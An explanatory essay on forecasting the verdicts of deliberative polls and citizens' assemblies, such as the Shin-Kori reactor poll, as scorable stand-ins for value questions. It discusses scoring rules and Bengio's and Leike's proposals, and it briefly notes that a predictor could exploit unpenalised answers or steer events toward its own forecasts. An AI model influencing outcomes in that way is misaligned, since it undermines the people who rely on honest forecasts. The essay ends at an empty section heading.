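# Predicting the outcomes of deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies as checkable stand-ins for answers to value questions

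## What are deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, and what would it take to predict one?

Two people can agree on every relevant fact and still disagree about whether an AI system should report its user's crimes, and nothing they observe later will prove either of them right. Questions like this are *value questions*, unlike the question of whether a drug lowers blood pressure, which a clinical trial can settle. An AI system's advice on value questions is hard to check because, however sensible it sounds, there is no answer key to compare it with.

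The related question of what 500 randomly chosen citizens would say about the reporting of crimes after a weekend of study and discussion does have an answer. Somebody could hold the weekend and count the responses. One proposal for checking AI systems on questions of value relies on this: the system forecasts what such a group would decide, and occasionally someone convenes a real group to test the forecast. Why anyone should defer to the group is a separate question. To see how hard the forecasting would be, we first need to know what these groups do and what they produce.

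Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are types of *mini-public*, a group of citizens, chosen by lot or by quota to resemble a population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a view. The other main type is the citizens' jury. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports that the mini-publics in an OECD database had a median of 40 participants, and three quarters had fewer than 78. A mini-public's *verdict* is whatever it reports when it finishes, which may be a set of percentages, a majority vote or a document.

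### The deliberative poll: two reactors in South Korea

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and means to study it. According to *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced briefing material, bring them together in small groups, let them question experts who disagree with one another, and then survey them again. The Stanford laboratory that developed the method has run more than 150 such polls. Four of its largest American polls, held between 2019 and 2023, each had between 393 and 962 participants. Participants don't have to reach agreement, and the poll produces two distributions of individual answers, one from before the deliberation and one from after.

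A deliberative poll in South Korea in 2017 had unusually direct consequences. Moon Jae-in had just become president after promising to move the country away from nuclear power and to stop construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, near the city of Ulsan. The reactors were less than a third built, and $1.4 billion had already been spent. Once in office, his government put the decision to a panel of citizens instead. *South Korea to push ahead with nuclear power plants* (2017), a news report from the day of the result, notes that the government had promised beforehand to accept whatever the panel recommended. The decision involved a lot of engineering and accounting, but those could not settle it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* called the choice a contested political decision "raising value questions" and asked whose values technocrats would use if they made it alone.

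A nine-member committee under Kim Ji-hyung ran the exercise, and Participedia, an online archive of public participation cases, has a detailed account. The committee first surveyed a random sample of 20,000 people, spread over 160 combinations of region, sex and age. Of these, 5,981 were interested in taking part. The committee drew 500 of them, balancing the panel by sex, age and opinion on the reactors (for, against or undecided).

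The 500 participants had 33 days to deliberate, and 478 of them attended an orientation in mid-September. At the end of the month, a 70-page sourcebook went out by post. The committee wrote the chapters on the procedure and on nuclear power in Korea, and each camp wrote one chapter. Half the copies had the two camps' chapters in reverse order, so that neither side always came first. A panel of experts checked the numbers in the book, but nobody reviewed the arguments. Participants also had eleven online lectures, one on the procedure and five from each side, and experts from both camps answered questions throughout.

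From 13 to 15 October, 471 panel members met in the city of Cheonan for four sessions: the general case for and against, safety and the environment, the economics, and a closing deliberation. Each session began with presentations from the two camps. Groups of nine or ten then talked for an hour, after which everyone reconvened and each group could put one question to each side. The side being questioned had two minutes to answer, its opponents had two minutes to rebut, and the first side had one more minute to reply. Many participants complained that an hour was too short for a group that size, and that much of it was spent agreeing on how to word its question for each side.

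The committee surveyed the panel four times. The first survey was used for recruitment. The second asked about knowledge, values and trust, but not about whether to resume or halt construction. The third took place on arrival at Cheonan and the fourth at the end of the weekend. *신고리 원전 공론조사 데이터 분석을 통한 기술 시민권 탐색* (김, 김 and colleagues, 2018), a reanalysis of the panel's data, followed the 471 participants from the first survey to the last. At recruitment, 36.7 percent wanted to resume construction, 29.1 percent wanted to halt it, and about a third were undecided or did not know. By the end, 56.3 percent were for resuming, 40.6 percent were for halting, and 3 percent were undecided. The committee also asked a final question with no undecided option, to which 59.5 percent answered resume and 40.5 percent answered halt.

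Support for the reactors rose by about twenty points as a share of all participants, but barely moved as a share of those who took a side. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), which tried to reproduce the poll with AI agents, used the second measure. It put the share for resuming construction at 57.0 percent in the first survey, 59.3 percent on arrival at Cheonan and 59.2 percent after three days of deliberation there. The head counts that 김 and colleagues published give shares about a point lower, 55.8 percent at the start and 58.1 at the end, and also show little change.

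Individual opinions changed much more than the overall balance did. At the end, 197 of the 471 participants gave a different answer than they had at recruitment. Of these, 154 had been undecided and picked a side, 81 for resuming and 73 for halting. Only 33 people switched sides, 23 towards resuming and 10 towards halting. The panel also seemed to learn about nuclear power. Its average score on an eight-question quiz rose from 2.8 correct answers before deliberation to 6.0 after it, although 김 and colleagues point out that the committee used identical questions each time, so some of the gain may come from practice.

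The committee had announced in advance that it would recommend what the majority wanted if the gap between the camps was larger than the sampling error. The chairman's public statement of 20 October, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문* (김, 2017), reported a gap of 19 points and a margin of error of plus or minus 3.6 points, and recommended finishing the reactors. It also made a second recommendation, on nuclear power in general, which had not been part of the original assignment. The committee had added a question on this because the nuclear industry and its academic allies argued during the process that the country should keep or expand nuclear power. Here the panel leaned against nuclear power, with 53.2 percent in favour of reducing it, 35.5 percent keeping it as it was and 9.7 percent expanding it. The committee forwarded both answers, along with the panel's preferred safeguards, the most popular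 of which was stricter safety standards, at 33.0 percent.

Moon accepted the result two days later. He promised to "quickly resume" construction, according to World Nuclear News' industry report *South Korean president accepts public decision*, and ruled out any further new reactors in the same announcement, according to Participedia. The company building the plant had stopped work in July to wait for the citizens' decision. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reported that the company expected a three-month pause to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million) in upkeep of the site and equipment, which doesn't include the cost of running the panel.

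### Assemblies and juries

A *citizens' assembly* is smaller than most deliberative polls and lasts much longer. Schmidt and Aitken (2022), in *Citizens' Assemblies*, a briefing for the Scottish Parliament, give the usual size as 50 to 200 people and divide the work into three phases. Members first learn about the subject from experts, then hear campaigners from each side and sometimes consult the wider public. In the last phase, they deliberate among themselves and usually make recommendations. The big difference from a deliberative poll is that members help write what they vote on in this last phase.

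British Columbia held one of the best-known assemblies in 2004, to decide whether the province should change how it elects its legislature. Participedia's *British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform* shows how much work recruitment can be. Organisers sent more than 23,000 letters to people chosen at random from the electoral roll. About 1,700 expressed interest and 964 came to a selection meeting, where a second draw picked one man and one woman from each of the 79 electoral districts. The draw picked no Indigenous members, so the organisers added two by lot from those who had attended, bringing the total to 160 members.

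The members met from January to November and received $150 a day plus travel, lodging and childcare. The assembly's budget was $5.5 million, or roughly $34,000 per member. Members spent six weekends on lectures and small-group discussion. In May and June they held some fifty public hearings, which about 3,000 people attended, and they had around 1,600 written submissions to read. In the autumn they agreed on what they wanted from an electoral system (seats in proportion to votes, local representation and choice for the voter) and narrowed the options to two. Under the single transferable vote, voters rank individual candidates in districts that elect several representatives. Under the mixed-member system, they vote once for a local representative and once for a party. The assembly chose the transferable vote by 123 to 31, and then voted 146 to 7 to recommend it to the province. Voters decided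 the matter in a referendum the following May. A majority voted yes, but fewer than the 60 percent required.

A *citizens' jury* usually has 12 to 25 people who meet for a few days. The organisers recruit the jurors by lot or quota and set them a question. Witnesses give evidence and answer the jurors' questions, and the jurors then confer and return an answer. 김 and colleagues put the typical jury at around 20, which organisers choose because it allows concentrated discussion. A jury ought to be the cheapest of the formats to repeat, because there are fewer people to house and pay, and for fewer days. The drawback is that one person's change of mind shifts the result by five percentage points in a jury of 20, compared with about a fifth of a point in a panel of 471.

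The names don't always match the format. News reports called the Shin-Kori panel a "citizens' jury" and its members "jurors", but its size, repeated surveys and results given as percentages made it a deliberative poll. Anyone collecting past cases to test a forecaster would have to sort them by what the participants did.

### What there is to predict

Predicting a deliberative poll means predicting one or more numbers. A forecast has to specify the exact question wording and answer options, as well as the population, the briefing and the length of the deliberation. The Shin-Kori panel produced two figures for the same choice at the end of the same weekend, 56.3 percent and 59.5 percent, because one question allowed people to stay undecided and the other did not. A forecast of "support for resuming" could have meant either one. Another difficulty is that organizers can add questions during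 the process. The Shin-Kori committee added one on the long-term future of nuclear power because of a dispute that arose after the process began, and a forecaster working from the original assignment would have had no reason to predict the answer.

For an assembly that votes, a forecaster has to predict which option will win, and perhaps by how much, but the options may not exist yet when the forecast is due. The British Columbia assembly was free to recommend the existing electoral system or any single alternative compatible with the constitution and parliamentary government. It narrowed the choice to two only in its final months. The public hearings would also have misled a forecaster, because speakers mostly wanted some kind of mixed-member system, which the assembly rejected by about four to one.

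An outcome that takes the form of a text is harder still to predict. The Citizens' Assembly of Scotland, which met between 2019 and 2020, had to answer questions as broad as "What kind of country are we seeking to build?" Schmidt and Aitken summarise its answer as a ten-point vision and 60 recommendations, on subjects from the conduct of politicians to the working week. No one can grade a forecast of such a document without first breaking it into smaller questions. Somebody could have asked beforehand, "Will the report recommend a universal basic income?", but a referee would still have to decide whether a call to look into the idea counts as a yes.

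What the authorities do after the verdict is another prediction target, because they don't always follow it. Moon followed the panel on the reactors, but British Columbia kept its old electoral system even though its assembly had voted 146 to 7 to change it.

### Grading a forecast

A *predictor* is any system that gives probabilities for the possible answers to a factual question. Suppose that in September 2017 a predictor had given a probability of 0.8 to the event "more than half of the panel will choose to resume construction". More than half did, so 0.8 was a better forecast than 0.6 and a worse one than 0.95. The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecast of 0.8 scores (1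 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and it would have scored (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if the event had not happened. A predictor that answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 each time.

The squaring may look arbitrary, but it gives a predictor a reason to be honest. Take a predictor that believes an event has probability p and reports q. Its expected cost is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term on the right does not depend on the report. The first is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so a predictor minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it actually assigns. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. The unsquared distance between forecast and outcome is not proper. Under that rule, a predictor that assigns a 70 percent chance expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so it would do better by overstating its confidence.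 Under the Brier score, reporting 1 instead of 0.7 raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

A predictor is *calibrated* if the things to which it gives a probability of 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for its other probabilities. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts. A single mini-public cannot show it, since a forecast of 0.8 is compatible with either result. A calibrated predictor can still be uninformative. Suppose 100 mini-publics each answer one yes-or-no question, and half answer yes. A predictor that says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.25, but its forecasts are the same for every question. Another predictor says 0.9 for fifty of the questions, of which 45 turn out yes, and 0.1 for the other fifty, of which 5 do. It is also calibrated, but it gets a better average score of 0.09 because it distinguishes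 the questions likely to get a yes from those likely to get a no.

The same arithmetic works for the percentages a deliberative poll produces, once someone divides the range into bands. A predictor might have given the final Shin-Kori share a probability of 0.1 of falling below 45 percent, 0.3 of landing between 45 and 55, 0.5 between 55 and 65, and 0.1 above that. The result, 59.5, fell in the third band. Squaring the error in each band and adding the results gives 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.36, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 0 and one that puts all its probability on a wrong band scores 2. (This version counts the error twice on a question with two answers, so the 0.04 above would become 0.08; scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same version.) The choice of bands also matters, because with a single cut at 50 percent, a predictor that expected 51 and one that expected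 59 could earn the same score, although 59 was much closer to the result.

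## How does a question about values become a forecast that can be scored?

A scoring rule can only grade forecasts of events, and "an AI agent ought to report fraud" does not describe an event. An organiser therefore writes down the value question and replaces it with a *proxy question*, which asks what a specified mini-public would decide if it met. The organiser also sets the population, format, briefing material, wording, answer options and date. The predictor then gives a probability for each possible verdict, assuming the panel meets. The organiser stores the forecast where nobody can change it and, if the panel meets, compares it with the verdict.

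### Writing the question down

One value question is whether an AI agent that finds evidence of its user's fraud should report it. A first attempt at a proxy might be "Would the public, after thinking it over, want AI agents to report fraud?" This is too vague for anyone to score a forecast of it, even though it looks factual. The public could be that of one country or of the world, and thinking it over could take five minutes or five months. Reporting could mean calling the police or speaking to the user's boss. If 40 percent of people wanted the agent to call the police and another 30 percent wanted it to speak to the user first, one referee would count that as a yes and another as a no.

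The table gives a version that a referee could score, for an imaginary deliberative poll in Canada.

| What to settle | Choice in the example |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults living in Canada |
| Panel | 400 people chosen by lot, balanced by age, sex, region, education and initial opinion |
| Format | One weekend of small-group discussion, with questions to experts from both sides |
| Briefing | A 30-page booklet, complete before the forecast |
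| Dates | Forecast due 1 May 2027; panel meets 12–13 June 2027 |
| Wording | "An AI agent keeps the books of a small company. It finds invoices that make it very likely that the owner, who gave it the job, is cheating a supplier. What should it do?" |
| Answers | (a) Report the owner to the authorities at once. (b) Tell the owner, and report to the authorities if the owner does not put it right. (c) Tell the owner and nobody else. (d) Carry on and tell nobody. (e) Don't know. |
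| Quantity to forecast | Share of all participants, including the "don't knows", who choose (a) or (b) in the private survey at the end |

The last row gives the rule for counting "don't knows", which avoids the ambiguity of the two Shin-Kori figures. The booklet also has to exist before the forecast, because a forecaster who hasn't seen it must guess how the organisers will present the case as well as how the panel will react.

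The rule for adding up the answers matters just as much. Suppose the panel splits 24, 33, 28, 5 and 10 percent across the five options. Under the rule in the table, 57 percent favour reporting. But only 24 percent want the agent to go straight to the authorities, and 61 percent want it to talk to the owner first. A newspaper could accurately headline any of these figures. Whoever writes the options therefore has some power over the result. Fixing them before the forecast at least stops anyone from choosing the most convenient total afterwards.

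This precision makes the answer narrower. The panel would be deciding about a case with a bookkeeping agent, a small company and strong evidence. Its verdict wouldn't directly settle what an agent in a hospital should do about a suspicious insurance claim, or what the bookkeeper should do if the invoices merely looked odd. One value question turns into dozens of proxy questions, and the main practical reason for wanting a predictor is that nobody can afford a real panel for each of them.

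### What the forecast contains, and what "if" means

The predictor might centre its forecast of the share of the Canadian panel favouring reporting on 54 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, that gives an 84 percent chance of a majority for reporting, since 50 percent lies one standard deviation below the centre. With the same centre and a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance of a majority would be only about 66 percent. The standard deviation should be at least about 2.5 points, because random selection alone produces that much variation in a panel of 400 when opinion is near an even split. If 57 percent of the panel then chose (a) or (b), the 0.84 forecast of a majority would get a Brier score of about 0.026.

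Most proxy questions will never go to a real panel, so the forecast has to be conditional. Writing V for "a majority favours reporting" and C for "the panel meets", the quantity is

P(V | C) = P(V and C) / P(C).

If the panel never meets, the forecast is void. This matters because the reasons for holding a panel can carry information about what it will decide. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a scandal before June in which an AI agent silently helps its owner rob hundreds of suppliers. A panel would have a 99 percent chance of favouring reporting after such a scandal, and an 82 percent chance otherwise. Suppose the government would convene a panel with probability 0.5 after a scandal and 0.01 without one. If the panel went ahead, the chance that there had been a scandal would be about 85 percent, and the correct conditional forecast would be 96 percent. A company that wants to know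 what a panel would say, whatever the reason for holding it, needs the unconditional figure of 84 percent.

Each forecast correctly answers a different question. The organiser can make the two forecasts match by choosing at random which questions go to a real panel, because whether a panel meets then does not depend on the state of the world. Random selection also makes it possible to check a predictor on a small sample of its forecasts.

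### Opinion now, opinion after deliberation and the right answer

A telephone survey tomorrow could measure what Canadians now think about AI agents and fraud, although many of them would be hearing the question for the first time. The panel in June would measure what a sample of Canadians thinks after a weekend of study and argument, but neither result would show whether the agent ought to report the owner.

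Suppose the survey finds 68 percent support for reporting, and support in the panel's final vote is 57 percent. A predictor that forecast 68 percent described current opinion but missed the panel's vote by 11 points. A forecast of 57 percent would be correct even if the panel made a terrible moral mistake. This kind of audit can't detect such a mistake because it compares the forecast only with the vote. Whether the vote should carry any weight in deciding what agents do is a separate question.

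The probabilities can be misread in the same way. An 84 percent chance that a majority will favour reporting is a prediction about the participants' views, not the probability that reporting is right. A lawyer who thinks agents should never betray their users could accept the forecast, and even bet on it, without changing her mind about ethics.

In practice, the more likely error is to predict current opinion and mistake it for deliberated opinion. Surveys far outnumber deliberative polls, so a system trained on both will have seen much more current opinion. One good result wouldn't reveal the error. At Shin-Kori, for example, a forecaster who copied the first survey's split between the two camps would have seemed good at predicting deliberated opinion. Current opinion is therefore a natural baseline for a predictor to beat.

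### Why this suits a predictor without goals

Some AI researchers want to build systems that predict without trying to achieve anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed one called Scientist AI, which would form theories to explain its data and answer questions with probabilities, but would not act in the world or try to please its users. It is awkward to ask such a system what an agent *should* do, since it has no aims from which to answer, but it could be asked what a panel would vote for, which is an ordinary question about the world.

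The design separates claims from facts. Suppose the training data include a newspaper column with the sentence "An AI should always report fraud." The column is evidence that somebody wrote this, but that doesn't make it true. The system in the 2025 proposal treats a sentence's truth as one possible cause of somebody writing it, alongside others such as the author's intentions. The system could also draw on measurements for a claim about a liquid's boiling point, but for a moral claim the only further data may be more people asserting or denying it.

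In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formally divide their predictor's training records into factual observations, such as measurements and proofs, and communication acts, which record that a named source said something at a certain time. They point out that people who disagree about whether moral claims can be true at all can still agree that "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is either true or false. If moral claims do have truth values, they write, the predictor has "no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth". They restrict their argument for its accuracy to determinate statements.

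"More than 200 of the 400 participants chose (a) or (b)" is a determinate statement, and anyone with the survey forms can check it. The 2026 paper also has a category of unobservable statements, such as those about agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs, whose probability a predictor can only infer. The scheme is designed to avoid taking sides on whether moral truths belong in that category too.

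Their design does need a value judgement at one point. Both papers describe using the predictor as a guardrail that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. In the 2025 version, the guardrail checks an action against the plausible readings of a safety rule or moral injunction and rejects it if it is too likely to violate at least one of them. In the 2026 version, the designers specify the harmful event in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision that humans should make, and they leave open whether the designers will choose the right event. Their formal analysis also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and they note that cases where withholding one carries risks need separate treatment. The fraud question is one of those cases, because answer (d) is to stay silent. A forecast of the panel's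 verdict could help the designers decide what to count as harm here, although the safety theorem would not guarantee that they chose correctly.

Both papers also deal with forecasts that change what they predict. Suppose the predictor's 84 percent assumes that nobody on the panel sees the forecast. If the organisers publish a probability q beforehand, some members follow the expected majority, and the chance of a majority becomes 0.54 + 0.4q. Publishing 0.84 would raise the chance to about 0.88 and make the forecast too low. The 2026 paper's consistency condition requires a forecast that remains correct after the effect of releasing it:

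q = P(majority | the published forecast is q).

Here only 0.90 satisfies it, since 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.90. Other cases may have several such values, or none. When there are several, the 2026 design requires software outside the predictor to choose among them using explicit, audited criteria. Another solution, described in the 2025 paper, is to ask what would happen if the forecast had no influence on the world. An organiser can make that assumption true by sealing the forecast until after the vote.

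The condition "if the panel meets" causes a problem when its probability, P(C), is zero. The formula for a conditional probability then becomes zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies it. Bengio and colleagues treated this in 2025 as a safety problem, because a system that can give any answer without penalty could use that freedom to influence events. They suggested that the guardrail reject questions whose premise is impossible or extremely unlikely. Questions about panels that nobody would ever hold come close to this case, and giving each question a real chance of going to a panel avoids it.

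The 2026 design also forbids developers to reward a predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on how its forecasts turned out after release, because that could favour predictors that steer events towards their own forecasts. Developers may still include real verdicts in a later version's training data as ordinary observations. The ban is hard to reconcile with auditing, because people would naturally use audit results to pick the best predictor. Sealing the forecasts helps, because a forecast is unlikely to sway a panel if no member has seen it.

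### Christiano's predicted moderator

The idea of predicting a trusted judge's decisions and consulting the judge only occasionally is older than these papers. *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Christiano, 2016) applied it to comments on internet forums. A careful moderator could improve a forum by reading every comment, but that takes too much time. In this scheme, readers vote on comments as usual, and the moderator judges a small number of them. A machine learning model learns from these cases how readers' votes relate to the moderator's decisions, then predicts what the moderator would decide about the rest. The forum shows or hides comments based on those predictions. Christiano called this "virtual moderation".

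The model uses the readers' votes as evidence to predict the moderator's judgement. If the moderator tends to dislike jokes that readers love, the model can learn to mark those jokes down. Similarly, in the fraud example, the survey is evidence for predicting the panel's decision. Current opinion helps predict that decision, but the predictor has to learn when the two differ.

Christiano thought the scheme would fail if the moderator were the only source of information about which comments were worth showing, because the model would have nothing to predict from. He also thought it would be technically difficult to learn from so few decisions, and that people might manipulate the model. In one attack raised in discussion, someone creates fake accounts that vote in a fixed pattern on comments the moderator is sure to hide. Once the model has learned to associate that pattern with hidden comments,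 the attacker repeats it on a comment they want to suppress. Christiano replied that a good learning algorithm would do nearly as well on average as one that ignored the fake accounts. He conceded that attackers who could also post their own material would make prediction harder, and that the scheme might encourage hard-to-detect spam.

A week after Christiano's post, Dai's *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions* (2016) compared his proposal with an earlier idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, in which people bet on what moderators would decide. Dai suggested using both. The model would set the opening odds, people would bet against it where they thought it was wrong, and the moderators would review the comments that caused the most disagreement. A commenter objected that any such system would need many more decisions from trusted people. Christiano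 saw no theoretical minimum on the number of decisions, and thought a moderator who charged a great deal for each one might only have to make a few. He hoped that similar systems would eventually structure policy discussions with much higher stakes, but he also expected AI to make sophisticated manipulation easier.

*Venire* (2024) describes a related system for teams of moderators on Reddit. Its model uses past moderation logs to predict how each moderator would respond to a new case. When it predicts disagreement, it recommends a panel review, in which several moderators vote on the outcome. This directs moderators' time to the cases where a single moderator's decision would be most arbitrary. The panel votes would be a poor test of a predictor's overall accuracy, though, because the cases are selected for predicted disagreement and so aren't typical.

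### Leike's simulated mini-publics

Christiano's moderator is one person with settled habits who can judge a comment in a minute, but Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wanted to predict the judgments of whole groups of citizens. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Leike (2023) observed that technology companies mostly decide for themselves how their AI systems should handle contested questions, and he wanted a process that included the public. Citizens could help write general rules for an AI system, but they couldn't judge every example that developers use to train it. He estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an AI developer may have millions of value questions and want provisional answers within minutes.

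His proposal has four steps:

1. Collect value questions that AI systems already face, such as difficult requests to a chatbot.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to help them with the facts, and record the discussions and decisions. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that participant's background text.
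4. For a new question, run copies of the model with different backgrounds, have them deliberate, and combine their conclusions into an answer.

Leike asked for background texts because people with the same age, sex and income often disagree. He imagined a button in ChatGPT for objecting to a response. If the chatbot told the Canadian bookkeeper's owner that it would keep quiet about the invoices, the owner's business partner could press the button to start a simulated deliberation and then read the whole discussion. If the simulated citizens disagreed with the chatbot, the case could go to human reviewers and then into the chatbot's training.

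Simulating a deliberation is more ambitious than forecasting a vote. A predictor could estimate the Canadian result from survey data and past polls without simulating any discussion. Simulation also produces arguments that people can inspect, but plausible arguments don't guarantee an accurate verdict. Leike considered three ways to measure success. The first, the usual training measure, is how well the model reproduces the recorded text, but this puts too much weight on wording. The second is how well participants think the model represents them. The third is whether simulated mini-publics reach the same decisions as real ones, which was closest to what he cared about but also the most expensive to measure. He wanted checks against real people to continue while the system was in use, and noted that these checks only work if the simulated backgrounds belong to people who can be found and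 asked to deliberate.

The result depends heavily on how the system combines the simulated opinions. Leike discussed letting the participants debate until they compromise, ordinary voting, and quadratic voting, in which people can buy extra votes on the issues they care most about, with each extra vote costing more than the last. Ordinary voting tends to override minorities with strong views. A system that pushes participants to compromise more readily than real people do might produce more agreement, but the simulation would be less faithful. For a forecast of the Canadian poll, the specification already settles how to combine the opinions, because the organisers count individual answers.

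Leike acknowledged other weaknesses. Language models pick up stereotypes from their training data, and the people recorded in the second step have far more influence than everybody else. Nobody is clearly responsible for a bad decision, and most of those affected would have to trust technology they don't understand. A democratic process can also produce a silly result. His example was Boaty McBoatface, which won a public poll to name a British research ship. He advised against relying too heavily on simulations for important decisions, which he thought should always involve real people.

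Models in 2023 were poor at simulating people who learn about an unfamiliar subject and change their minds, and this is the weakness that matters most for prediction. A simulated Canadian whose view of AI and fraud never changes can only reproduce the opinions that a survey would have found before the weekend. Making the simulated citizens better informed does not straightforwardly solve this because, as Leike noted, education tends to change people's values as well as their knowledge. A simulated panel that is much cleverer than the real one may reach a better decision but predict the real panel's decision less accurately.

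## Does the verdict of a deliberating body, or a forecast of it, carry moral weight?

Suppose the Canadian panel meets and 57 percent of its members want the bookkeeping agent to report the fraud. The company that sells the agent might reasonably ask why it should care what 228 strangers think. The Shin-Kori panel had power because the government had promised to do what it recommended. That promise bound only the government, so it doesn't explain why a company that has promised nothing should change its product. It also doesn't explain why the government was right to make the promise.

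Defenders of mini-publics give different reasons for listening to a panel's verdict. The verdict may show what the public would think if everyone had the chance to study the issue. The panel may be more likely than other bodies to find the right answer. Or it may be a fair way to settle a question on which people will never agree. Which of these reasons someone accepts will affect whether they think a forecast could do a panel's job.

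### What everyone else would think

Fishkin bases his case for the deliberative poll on the fact that most people have little reason to study most public questions, because a single vote hardly ever changes the outcome. Ordinary surveys therefore collect many opinions that people formed while answering. If people in a random sample change their minds after studying a question under good conditions, that is evidence that the rest of the population would too. DeliberationBench, the AI benchmark by Hewitt and colleagues, relies on this idea when it uses deliberative polls as its standard.

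A deliberative poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic shows the appeal of giving weight to such verdicts. Many participants arrived opposed to having two-thirds of Parliament choose the president, which they called a "politician's republic", but left preferring this to direct election. They had concluded that only political parties could run a nationwide campaign, so a direct election was more likely to produce a party politician. An Australian who shared their original view and heard about this on television had a good reason to reconsider.

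Fishkin describes a trilemma in which reformers who secure two of political equality, careful deliberation and mass participation usually have to give up the third. A mini-public gives up mass participation, and Fishkin doesn't claim that it is as good as a whole country deliberating. In *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics* (2020), he replies to a critic who thinks that the lack of mass participation makes mini-publics unacceptable even as a second best.

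Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) to "blind deference", meaning deference to someone without any reason to expect their decisions to match those you would make if you considered the matter carefully with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks candidates by tossing a coin. When a panel splits, she argues, an outsider has no more reason to assume that the majority shares her values than that the minority does. A Korean who hadn't followed the reactor debate couldn't tell whether people with her values were in the panel's 59.5 percent majority or its 40.5 percent minority. Lafont also worries about referendums in which people with no view of their own vote for whatever a mini-public recommended. If they raise a proposal's support from 65 to 80 percent, the result exaggerates how many citizens are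 convinced, which hurts those still campaigning against it.

This seems too strong as a claim about probability. Somebody who knows nothing about how she differs from the average Korean should think there is about a 60 percent chance that she would have ended up with the majority. Robert Goodin, another political philosopher, pressed Lafont on a similar point, citing a proof by Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule would. Lafont agrees that a person who defers to the majority for this reason isn't deferring blindly.

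Few people know so little about themselves, though. Someone who lives beside the reactors, or who belongs to a small religious minority, may have good reason to expect to be outvoted, and the average doesn't help them. Organisers could help by publishing the panel's reasons and breaking down the result by the values participants reported beforehand, so that outsiders could see what people like them concluded. Lafont discusses a survey by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien that suggests people want this kind of information. Respondents were more willing to accept a citizens' assembly's decision if they saw its members as like themselves. They wanted the assembly to include people who shared whatever trait mattered most to the issue, as well as people from the opposing camp.

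Lafont thinks people need the reasons behind even a matching answer. "You may blindly obey decisions," she writes, "but you cannot blindly make them your own." A majority might allow gene editing of human embryos because it considers the technique harmless, or because it thinks the benefits to many people justify risks to a few. Anyone who accepts the second reason has accepted a principle with consequences far beyond embryos.

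She still sees many uses for mini-publics. In passages from her book quoted in Equality by Lot's *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), she suggests that a minority could use a panel's considered opinion to challenge a settled majority in the wider public. She also accepts giving panels some decision-making power, as in a scheme where citizens propose topics and only the proposals that survive a panel's scrutiny go to parliament. But she rejects panels whose decisions take effect without passing through the rest of the public.

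For AI systems, the usual alternative to a panel is a decision by the company's own staff, whose values probably resemble the public's less than a random sample's do. Lafont's argument therefore gives the company little reason to ignore the panel and keep deciding alone, but more reason to publish the verdict with the arguments behind it and let people contest it before the company acts on it.

### Are panels more likely to be right?

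The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy on the ground that it draws on collective intelligence. According to *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025), democratic procedures are supposed to do this by pooling knowledge scattered among many people and bringing different kinds of knowledge into contact, so that people correct one another and think of new reasons and proposals.

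Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, is an older argument that doesn't depend on discussion. It concerns a vote between two answers, one of which is right. If each voter independently has a probability p of choosing the right one, and p is above one half, then the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. With p = 0.55, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84 percent of the time, and in a group of 401 about 98 percent. If p is below one half, the chance falls towards zero as the group grows. With p = 0.45, the majority in a group of 401 is right only about 2 percent of the time.

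Members of a panel are not independent, because they read the same booklet and hear the same experts. Suppose the booklet has a one in five chance of being misleading, and each member has a 45 percent chance of being right if it is misleading and a 57.5 percent chance if it is not. The average member is still right 55 percent of the time, but the majority of 401 is now right only about 80 percent of the time, and recruiting more people would not help.

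The bigger problem with value questions is that nobody can measure p without an answer key. Learning the facts should help where a moral disagreement rests on a factual mistake, such as one about how often agents misread invoices. Beyond that, anyone who says the panel is probably right is relying on a general faith in discussion.

David Estlund's version of the argument, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, is more modest. He holds that a democratic decision has authority because it came from a procedure that reasonable people can accept and that does better than chance at finding the right answer. A particular decision can be wrong and still bind people, much as a criminal court's verdict can. Defenders of a panel therefore don't have to prove each verdict right, but they do have to show that the procedure beats chance. Lafont argues that someone who follows the majority for Estlund's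 sort of reason still defers blindly, since a correct decision may go against that person's values. This objection will seem strange to someone who cares above all about getting the right answer.

### Fairness, injustice and the people left out

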